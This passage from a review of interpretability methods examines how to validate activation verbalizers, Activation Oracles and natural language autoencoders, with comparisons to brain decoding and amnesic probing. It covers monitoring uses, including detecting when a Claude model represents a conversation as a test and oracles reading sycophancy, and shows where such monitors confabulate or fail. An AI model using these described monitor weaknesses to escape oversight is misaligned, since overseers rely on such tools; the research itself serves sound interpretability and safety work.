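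This suggests that EEG contains some information about the sentence, but the test used new repetitions of sentences that also occurred in training, so a decoder could pass it by recognising familiar sentences. The signal was also very weak. Two recordings from the same person on the same day were 21.7% similar when the sentence was the same and 21.5% similar when it was different. When Zhang and colleagues scored generated text instead of embeddings, EEG and noise were nearly tied again, with BLEU-1 scores of 14.36 and 14.18 respectively for the BART-based decoder.

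Another approach is to make the decoder state what it has read before the language model takes over. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-CLIPLM*, used EEG only to choose up to five keywords from a vocabulary of 100. A language model then wrote a sentence from the keywords, and the researchers checked whether the correct sentence was among the five most similar to it in a set of 300 to 400. The keywords can be swapped without changing anything else:

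| Keywords given to the language model | Correct sentence in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random | 12.3% |
| Decoded from EEG | 67.6% |
| Taken from the correct sentence | 91.2% |

Choosing five sentences at random would succeed less than 2% of the time, so most of the 12.3% success rate comes from the rest of the system. With 12.3% as the floor and 91.2% as the ceiling, the decoded keywords achieve 70% of the possible improvement.

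This result is limited because the prompts include similar sentences retrieved from the full set, which contains the correct one. The task is therefore closer to choosing from a list than to writing freely. The control also replaces the keywords without changing the EEG decoder, so it shows that the language model needs the right keywords, but not that they came from the brain. Showing that would require a comparison with a keyword decoder trained on noise. The comparison matters here because Yang and colleagues used the same collection on which EEG had repeatedly done no better than noise.

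### Counting in inner speech

Sometimes researchers can remove the part of the prior that would produce the effect they are looking for. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of people with paralysis to test whether a decoder could pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for. Two participants counted the shapes of a certain kind and colour in a grid of 100. The researchers didn't tell them how to count, but expected them to say the numbers silently.

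Kunz and colleagues' decoder turned brain activity into speech sounds, and a language model turned the sounds into words. The language model allowed only number words and treated each word independently of its neighbours. An ordinary language model would have been useless as evidence, because it has learned that "four" tends to follow "three" and could produce a counting sequence by itself. Even with the restricted model, the decoded numbers rose over the course of the trials, with slopes of 0.48 for one participant and 0.33 for the other.

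A decoder restricted to numbers outputs numbers for any brain activity, so the researchers also measured the slopes it produces when nobody is counting. They took recordings of the same participants silently saying ordinary sentences and joined random groups of three to match the length of a counting trial. They made as many of these joined recordings as there were counting trials, decoded them in the same way and calculated the slope. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the decoded numbers did not tend to rise.

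This null is more informative than noise because it keeps real brain activity, inner speech, the trial length and the number-only vocabulary, and removes only the counting. The researchers also ran a check with the ordinary language model and its full vocabulary restored. The decoder then produced averages of 0.45 and 2.0 number words per counting trial in the two participants, compared with 0 and 0.09 for the sentences.

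Beating a shuffled null shows that a decoder's output is related to the target, but not that it is accurate. In this study, Kunz and colleagues measured the word error rate of decoded sentences, which is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct a sentence, divided by the length of the correct sentence. They estimated chance by pairing the decoded sentences with the wrong targets. A decoder that wrote every correct sentence five times over would have an error rate of 400%, while one that wrote nothing would have an error rate of 100%. The repeating decoder would still beat this chance level, because its output would fit the wrong targets even worse.

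When participants thought freely in response to prompts, the decoded text was mostly gibberish with a few plausible phrases. The researchers chose not to publish it, partly because they couldn't tell whether it represented anyone's thoughts.

### Privileged information

Verbalizers have a language prior too. They can also recover the input text, since activations contain nearly everything in it, and then answer from their own knowledge. Suppose an Activation Oracle receives the activation at the end of "The city of Paris is in France" and answers that the statement is true. It may have read the target model's assessment, or it may have recovered the words and assessed them itself. A linear truth probe is much less able to do this, since its only information about geography comes from its training statements.

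*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) defines privileged information about a model as information that someone can learn by inspecting the model's internal states but not through ordinary access, such as prompting. Most of the paper's experiments test whether a verbalizer conveys anything about the target model beyond the text that the target received, which is a weaker condition.

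The researchers examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a prompt and has a copy of the model, with no additional training, continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the reading model to answer questions about all the activations from a layer. The test questions came from earlier work on verbalizers and asked for facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the question and the original text, with no activations. The table shows the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

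| Target and reading model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst despite generous scoring. It produced one answer for each layer into which the researchers inserted the activation, and they counted the result as correct if any of those answers was right.

LIT and the text-only model tie on Llama 3. The text-only model there is the same model as the target, so it computes much the same activations itself. These questions therefore can't show whether LIT read the answer from the target or already knew it, and the tie isn't evidence that LIT ignores the activations.

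Li and colleagues then tested whether the questions could be answered from recovered text alone. They trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15, then had Llama 3 answer using only the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used all the layer's activations, accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. Reconstructions from a single activation were poorer, and answers based on them matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. A verbalizer could therefore get most of these scores by recovering the input text and answering questions about it as an ordinary chatbot would.

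### When the reader and the target know different things

To find out whose knowledge the answers reflect, Li and colleagues trained target models on facts about invented people, such as their country, favourite food and favourite sport. The verbalizers hadn't seen these facts. There were three versions of the data:

- **Original:** the attributes fit the associations of each name, so a reader can often guess the country.
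- **Shuffled:** the researchers reassigned the attributes at random.
- **Fantasy:** both the people and the attributes are made up, so no stereotype helps.

On the original version, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only model. Part of this gap arose because LIT had learned to answer briefly and only the first 20 tokens were scored. LIT's accuracy fell to 3% on the shuffled version and to zero on the fantasy version. The verbalizers' answers about the shuffled targets fit the original attributes better than the shuffled ones those targets had learned, so the verbalizers were apparently recovering the name and guessing the attributes from it rather than reading them from the activations.

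A score of zero could also mean that the activations didn't contain the attributes in a form the verbalizer could use. The opposite test addresses this problem. Li and colleagues trained the reading model on a larger set of fantasy facts and applied it to an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer would not have reported these facts, but LIT gave the attributes from its own training 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

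LIT's accuracy averaged 0.24 over the six attributes when both the target and the reader had learned the facts, and 0.27 when only the reader had. The comparison is rough because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing scores well above zero. But if the reader had relied on the target's knowledge, accuracy should have been clearly higher when the target had learned the facts too.

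These experiments tested only two methods on models with about eight billion weights, so they don't show that every verbalizer fails in this way. But because of these results, we can't treat a verbalizer's correct answer as evidence that the target model contains that information.

### Text recovery in Activation Oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this confound text inversion and tried to avoid it when writing training questions. They had a language model split a passage of the target's written reasoning in two, then write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. For example, the target may be close to abandoning an approach before it has written anything that shows it. Replacing the older questions with these raised the oracle's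 average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance.

One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and checks whether its answers differ. An oracle that only recognised the tokens would give the same answers and fail. But each activation also contains traces of the earlier text, so an oracle could pass by recovering that text. The test therefore rules out only the simplest form of text recovery.

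A more decisive test is to hold the text fixed and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbalizer to three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The verbalizer gave three different answers on identical prompts. If it had only been recovering the prompt, it would have given the same answer each time. This is good evidence that verbalizers can sometimes convey information about the target model that isn't in the text.

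Comparisons with a text-only model are harder to interpret. Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. An earlier oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the last activation and 2.10 when it read the last 50, which was better than the target model scored when asked the same question with the full text. But only the oracle had received special training, which could account for some of its advantage.

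A fairer baseline is to train a second model on the same questions, giving it the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project and found similar performance, but they were too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. If the result held across all tasks, oracles would add little to a system that monitors a model by reading its text, but they could still help locate information in particular activations or compare models.

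In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model, which sees no question, to reconstruct the input text from a single activation, and a second model to answer questions from that reconstruction alone. A researcher can then check whether a wrong answer came from a bad reconstruction. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.608, against 0.492 for the best verbalizer that answers directly and 0.423 for an Activation Oracle. The same language model supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers, which may have favoured the method.

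This makes the reading easier to inspect but doesn't remove the prior, because the model that reconstructs the text is itself a language model and can fill a gap with a plausible name or date. The scores also measure how much of the input it recovers, so even a perfect score would not show that the activations had revealed anything beyond the input.

### Which runs to compare

Together, these studies suggest six runs for validating a verbalizer. All of them use the same questions and the same scoring.

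| Run | What the reader receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | The activation in question | The result to explain |
| Shuffled activation | An activation from another input | The prior, plus whatever the inputs have in common |
| Noise | Random numbers of the same length and scale | What the reader writes when its input is meaningless |
| No activation | Only the question, in training as well | What the questions and typical answers give away |
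| Text only | The input text, with equivalent training | What the text and the reader's knowledge can supply |
| Different target | The same text, processed by a model with different knowledge | Whose knowledge the answers follow |

If the first four runs score about the same, the answers come from the questions and the prior, though the activation may still contain the information. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on the Qwen models tended to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But ranking the items by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" gave a score of 0.83, where guessing also gives 0.50. The prior had hidden a successful reading, so researchers should examine the answers' probabilities as well as the answers.

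Shuffled activations often give a higher baseline than noise. If every input is a statement about a city, an activation from the wrong statement still reveals that the topic is geography, so the reader can make a sensible guess. Shuffling within a topic tests whether the reader picks up the specific statement, while shuffling across topics tests whether it picks up anything at all. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shuffles across topics, looking for a hidden concept in activations from unrelated arithmetic questions, where finding it would indicate a bias in the oracle. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) keeps the activations unchanged and grades each description against a trait from a different group of models.

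If the real activation scores higher than the shuffled one but only the same as the text, the reader is using the activation, though perhaps only to recover the input. If it scores lower than the text, as Patchscopes did, either the activation lacks part of the text or the reader can't extract it. Neither result is evidence for or against privileged information, because a reader can convey some of that information and still lose more of the text's content than it adds.

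If a decoder given the real activation outperforms a reader given only the text, that is better evidence, as long as the reader had the same training and received everything the target had read. The target may have done work that the reader can't repeat in the time available, such as a long calculation. The advantage would then come from the target's computation, even though the text determines the answer.

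The run with a different target is the most informative for questions of fact. To test whether an oracle reads from the activations whether the target treats a statement as true, a researcher could train a copy of Llama to treat Paris as a city in Peru, then give the oracle both versions' activations for "The city of Paris is in France". If the oracle answers "true" both times, it is probably relying on its own knowledge of geography. If its answer changes, the text can't be the reason, because it was the same both times. The researcher should also confirm that the copy's own answers have changed, and should test statements that the training didn't affect, because an oracle might answer "false" more often for any retrained model.

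Averages over many questions don't show which individual claims came from the activation. For a single claim $c$ in answer to a question $q$, the researcher can compare its probability given the real activation $h$ with its probability given shuffled activations $h'$:

$$\log p(c \mid q, h) - \operatorname{E}_{h'}\!\left[\log p(c \mid q, h')\right].$$

A value near zero means that the reader would have been about as likely to make the claim anyway. Sampling several answers and keeping those that agree can't replace this measure, because a strong prior also produces the same answer every time, so agreement doesn't show where an answer came from. Filtering by agreement can still improve accuracy. In Bauer and colleagues' test with secret words, requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded about four-fifths of the items.

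## Scoring descriptions written in ordinary language

Unlike a probe's label, which is either right or wrong, a paragraph of English can be right about the subject and wrong about nearly everything else. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a natural language autoencoder. In the input text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave that name first as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

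Whether this counts as a good reading depends on the score. Researchers use five kinds:

| Score | Test | What can be wrong despite a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference | Compare the description with a text that someone else wrote | Names and other details, and the reference itself |
| Identification | Find the activation that the description belongs to among many | Anything beyond what sets that activation apart |
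| Reconstruction | Rebuild the activation from the description | Any detail that does not affect the rebuilding |
| Truth of claims | Check each claim against the input text | The description may be too vague to be useful |
| Discrimination | Use the description to tell a true account from similar false ones | Claims that none of the false accounts contradicts |

Scoring a description by its similarity to a correct text works when such a text exists, such as a story that someone heard in a scanner. Nobody has the correct description of an activation, so the nearest substitute is a summary of the input, and a verbalizer can score well just by summarising that input.

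Checking claims one by one catches the invented names, but it rewards vagueness. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports this problem in practice: the oracles it tested often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and gave confident falsehoods when pressed for specifics. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim $c$ is by

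$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c),$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations of which the claim is true. A claim that is true of every activation scores zero. A truth rate therefore means little without some measure of how specific the claims were.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe

Reconstruction has become the most prominent of these scores because researchers train natural language autoencoders to maximise it. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, both halves start as copies of the target model. A single round trip works as follows:

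1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder. The software puts the activation, multiplied by a constant, where the placeholder's word vector would normally go.
2. The verbalizer writes a description $z$, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads $z$ inside another fixed prompt. A fitted linear map turns its own activation at the last token into a rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$.

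The loss is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, after scaling every original activation $h$ to length 1. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which has the same formula as the $R^2$ of an encoding model. Always predicting the average activation gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Training therefore begins with examples from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting the next word. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

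The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer samples descriptions of an activation, and training makes those that allow a closer reconstruction more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the first stage's writing helps keep the text readable. The finished autoencoders reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

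The reconstructor is an encoding model whose input features are an English text. In an ordinary encoding model, the experimenter fixes the features before fitting. Here the verbalizer, which writes the text, is trained together with the reconstructor that checks it, and learns to write whatever the reconstructor can use. Testing the pair on new activations doesn't remove this dependence, because any private code they have developed would work there too.

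### What reconstruction can't guarantee

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can show that a description means what it appears to mean. Take a finished autoencoder and swap "France" and "Peru" in everything the verbalizer writes, then have the reconstructor swap them back before it rebuilds the activation. More generally, let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any one-to-one rewriting of texts. The altered pair computes

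$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V,$$

which is what the original pair computes. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the altered descriptions would learn that Paris is in Peru. The proof shows that such pairs are possible, and leaves open how often training produces them. Both the first training stage and the penalty favour ordinary English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes in small models trained on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor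 with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions, the share of false wording that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims mattered as much as before, so the fall was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

Dingeto found a different problem with a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, where most details in a description hardly affect the score. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound because the method has low sensitivity. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction changed little when the descriptions were paraphrased but got much worse when their content words were masked, which suggests that it relies on the general subject.

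Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested how false the descriptions could become. For the first training stage, they asked Claude to write related but untrue statements about each text. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally. A judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, against 7.6% for the normal one. One likely reason the FVE stayed high is that even the false statements usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner kept only the paragraph about the last token in Claude's original summaries, the FVE still reached 0.67.

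Training for reconstruction does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every training summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning eliminated it in fewer than 100 steps. A sentence that never changes carries no information about a particular activation and takes up limited space. A false statement that varies with the input can still help the reconstructor, so training creates no pressure to remove it.

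### Useful descriptions with false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions become more informative during training, using five settings where they knew some of what an activation should contain. Performance rose for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. For example, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test. This autoencoder had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor way to compare autoencoders built for different models. The researchers note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests can track progress but can't show that reading activations was necessary.

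Claude Haiku 4.5 measured confabulation by extracting the claims that could be checked against the input text and judging each one. Zhang and Turner report that, for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

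The reconstructor is only a weak check on such claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy in individual texts to show which claims to trust.

None of three studies found that further training reduced confabulation, though it might be expected to if true claims help reconstruction more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Zhang and Turner found that plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Reconstruction, measured by FVE, correlated with their confabulation index at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

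These correlations overstate how tightly the two are linked. Half of the index measures writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. The correlations also compare successive stages of a single training run, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, even if neither causes the other. But the share of unsupported or contradicted claims also rose, and none of the three studies found that reinforcement learning made a normally trained autoencoder more truthful.

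The same descriptions can still be useful. Lek and colleagues gave them to a judge model that could not see the input text. With descriptions from four released autoencoders, the judge classified properties of the text with 79–86% accuracy and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. Yet 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. If a description has the right subject and style, the judge can pick the right continuation even when every name in the description is wrong.

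A harder test used pairs of sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge answered a question about one sentence, using either that sentence's description or the other sentence's. The test compared the probabilities that the judge gave the correct answer in each case. Early in reinforcement learning, the geometric mean of the ratio of the first probability to the second rose from roughly 2–3 to 3–11. Part of this rise may have come from the wrong descriptions becoming more misleading, but it suggests that descriptions gain some specific information along with the false claims.

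Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. If the original and rebuilt activations both have length 1, the lowest expected loss for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that $z$ could describe. Imagine four equally likely activations that point north, south, east and west. The description "east or west" rules out half of them, but east and west average to zero, so the loss is 2, the same as with no description. The verbalizer gets no reward for this true and useful information.

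Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" now helps. On the three models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, with similar usefulness overall. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, because the new reward doesn't measure whether claims are true either.

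### Finding one activation among a thousand

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026). For each of 1,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, Chalnev generated a description, rebuilt an activation from that description, and looked for the closest match among the originals. In 95.7% of cases, the closest match was the activation the description came from.

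Chalnev cautions that this result mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. The matching uses the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer, so descriptions in a code private to the two would pass too. Even in plain English, a description needs only enough detail to rule out 999 mostly unrelated texts. As with pairwise identification in image decoding, it can pass by getting the general category right. In one of Chalnev's examples, a story about Alice giving apples to Bob became one about Sarah giving away marbles.

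Other tests showed how much information the descriptions lost. On all six classification tasks, a linear probe on the activation beat a judge reading the description. For multiplications with two-digit answers, a probe always read the first digit of the answer correctly from the activation, but the description contained that digit only 52% of the time and never gave the exact answer.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what that activation does. Reconstruction tests only whether the information is sufficient.

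### Lineups of true and false accounts

Denamganaï tested discrimination directly, using the autoencoders released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The activations came from near the end of real chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma.

For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of four aspects: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account, changing one or two claims in each. The new content words in an altered version had to be absent from the conversation, and a judge that read the conversation had to prefer the true account whichever of the two came first. Both orders were needed because the judge strongly favoured the first account. When it compared two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

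The next step is to rank the accounts using some evidence, such as the description of the activation. The score is the share of rivals that the true account ranks above, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, regardless of the number of rivals.

A good score can still come from the lineup itself. All the rivals are edits of the true account, so a judge may be able to spot the original without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each ranking with evidence from a different conversation and called the result the shuffled-evidence floor. The gain is the share of the headroom between this floor and a perfect score that the right evidence recovers:

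$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

Here is an invented lineup with four rivals, scored by how well each account matches a description:

| Account | Right description | Description from another conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **The user asks about trademark rules for a shop name (true)** | **0.71** | **0.40** |
| The user asks about copyright rules for a shop name | 0.74 | 0.42 |
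| The user asks about tax rules for a shop name | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| The user asks about trademark rules for a song title | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| The user asks about trademark rules for a menu | 0.66 | 0.38 |

With the right description, the true account beats three of the four rivals and scores 0.75. With the wrong description, it beats two and scores 0.50, which is the floor. The gain is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 50%. In the actual experiment, Denamganaï averaged the scores and floors over all conversations before calculating the gain. A judge model that read Qwen's descriptions had an average score of 0.615 and an average floor of 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12%.

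The table shows the main results for Qwen. In the identification column, the rivals in each lineup are true accounts of other conversations. For the last column, Denamganaï reworded the true account but left its rivals unchanged.

| Method and evidence | Identification score | Floor with false rivals | Score with false rivals | Gain | Gain after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, conversation | 0.970 | 0.603 | 0.999 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
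| Judge, description | 0.857 | 0.563 | 0.615 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor, description | 0.786 | 0.424 | 0.526 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Reconstructor, activation | 0.799 | 0.438 | 0.537 | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe, activation | 0.857 | 0.586 | 0.658 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The reconstructor methods turn each account into an activation, then compare that activation with either the real one or the one rebuilt from the description. These methods and the judge that read the description gained 58–74% on identification. Against false rivals, no method gained more than 18% unless it read the conversation.

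Rewording the true account reduced the gains of the reconstructor and the probe to levels that could be chance. Their earlier gains apparently came from recognising its wording, so those gains are little evidence of whether they could recognise its claims. The judge still had a small gain after the rewording, so the descriptions do carry some information about specific claims. For Gemma, the judge gained about 25% with either wording.

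A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the poor results. Gemma's reconstructor, which had never been trained with Qwen's verbalizer, gained 18.1% from Qwen's descriptions, about as much as Qwen's reconstructor did. Gemma's reconstructor did have an advantage on Gemma's descriptions, but only with the original wording. Other methods of reading activations did no better. The judge gained 19% from an Activation Oracle's answers and at most 7% from the logit lens. However, the oracle was given only the request "Describe this text.", which was not among its training questions.

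The judge that read the conversation serves as a ceiling, because the conversation determines whether each account is true. By the data processing inequality, neither the activation nor its description can contain more information about which accounts are true. The judge's near-perfect result is partly due to how the rival accounts were selected, since a similar judge had already removed those it couldn't reject. But a much smaller model, which only checks whether one text implies another, also gained 63% from the conversation, so the differences between the accounts were reasonably clear.

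These lineups can't show that a description reveals something the conversation doesn't. A separate experiment, on whether a hint caused an answer, addresses that question. The lineups also don't distinguish omissions from errors. A description that mentions only "a legal question about a business" contains nothing false, but the judge still has to guess between trademark and copyright. Either failure leaves someone monitoring a model without the answer, but only an error would mislead them.

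### Reading for themes and hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. They don't recommend trusting individual claims. To test this rule, they described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had also appeared earlier. Recurring claims were more often true. The rule is useful for claims about the input, but nobody has shown that it holds for claims about the model's own processing. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a verbalizer could repeat the same wrong guess across them.

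The researchers offer the tool mainly for forming hypotheses that other methods can check. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The evidence came from the training data, so the finding did not depend on the descriptions being reliable.

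The researchers also used descriptions to detect when Opus 4.6 represents a conversation as a test, which is harder to check. They flagged 4% of 50 ordinary coding conversations, but in 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5%. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but argue that it could be the artificial style or format of the prompts. The descriptions attribute a belief to the model, which these comparisons don't establish.

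Dingeto proposes training the target model so that chosen kinds of content remain easy to read from its activations, then checking claims against a probe instead of the reconstructor. On Pythia-160M, a separately fitted probe ranked true claims above false ones with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. When Dingeto edited false descriptions to achieve the best possible reconstruction, the probe still scored 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, about chance. The method requires changing the target model. It also requires deciding in advance which claims will matter, so it can't check the unexpected claims that make open-ended descriptions attractive.

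## Using interventions and planted answers that brains do not allow

The checks described so far vary the data, the decoder or the baseline, so they can't distinguish information that a trained model uses from information that it only contains. For example, an engineer could add one number to every activation of a language model, high for true statements and low for false ones, and prevent later layers from using it. A truth probe would find that number on new countries and new datasets, and would beat shuffled labels, randomized networks and the text-only floor. In an encoding model, truth would explain a share of the variance. Yet deleting the number would not change the language model's output.

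To tell them apart, researchers have to change the activity and watch the behaviour. In people, the methods for doing this are crude. A stroke can destroy the tissue a decoder would read speech sounds from, but it also destroys whatever else that tissue did, and other regions may take over some of the work during recovery. Surgeons operating on awake patients pass a weak current through points on the brain's surface and avoid cutting where it stops the patient from speaking. The current disturbs every neuron nearby, so this shows that the place matters for speech, but not that the decoded features do. Switching chosen neurons on and off with light is far more precise, but researchers use it almost entirely in animals.

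Researchers can change a single direction in a single activation of a language model. They can also train a model to hold a secret that they already know, then check a reading of its activations against that secret.

### Information that the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed how easily a network retains information that does not help with its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one set of networks, they used only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example and could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject and the object were singular. The table gives probe accuracy for one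 type of network, where guessing scores 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training pairs (%) | Property constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the vectors started out random, accuracy for tense in the same type of network fell from 82% to 61%, which is still above guessing.

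### Removing what a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a decodable property and watching how the model does without it. For a truth probe with weights $w$, the simplest version subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w ,$$

and lets the later layers continue from $\tilde{h}$.

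Subtracting a probe's direction once is often not enough to remove a signal, because the probe's weights also cancel noise. In the heartbeat example of Haufe and colleagues, the two channels record $(s+d,\ d)$, and the weights $(1,-1)$ cancel the noise $d$. The subtraction leaves $(s/2+d,\ s/2+d)$, from which a new decoder can still partly read the signal $s$. Elazar and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe after each subtraction and removed its directions too, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

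The study added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to measure how much performance drops regardless of which directions are removed. The second gives the model the correct labels back and retrains its final step. If performance doesn't recover, the removal also deleted information other than the labels.

They tested how well BERT predicts words from its last layer. In the version below, the input includes the word to be predicted, and BERT predicts 94% of words correctly before any removal.

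| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction without them (%) | Without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed word class | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad word class | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

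Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, yet removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), though six properties are too few to establish much. BERT may still use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already used them. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

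The most extreme figures in the table are the least trustworthy. An activation in this BERT has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions harmed word prediction nearly as much. Even with the correct labels restored, word prediction recovered to only 74% for grammatical roles. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones, for both grammatical roles and detailed word classes. By the method's own standard, that result gives no evidence that BERT used either.

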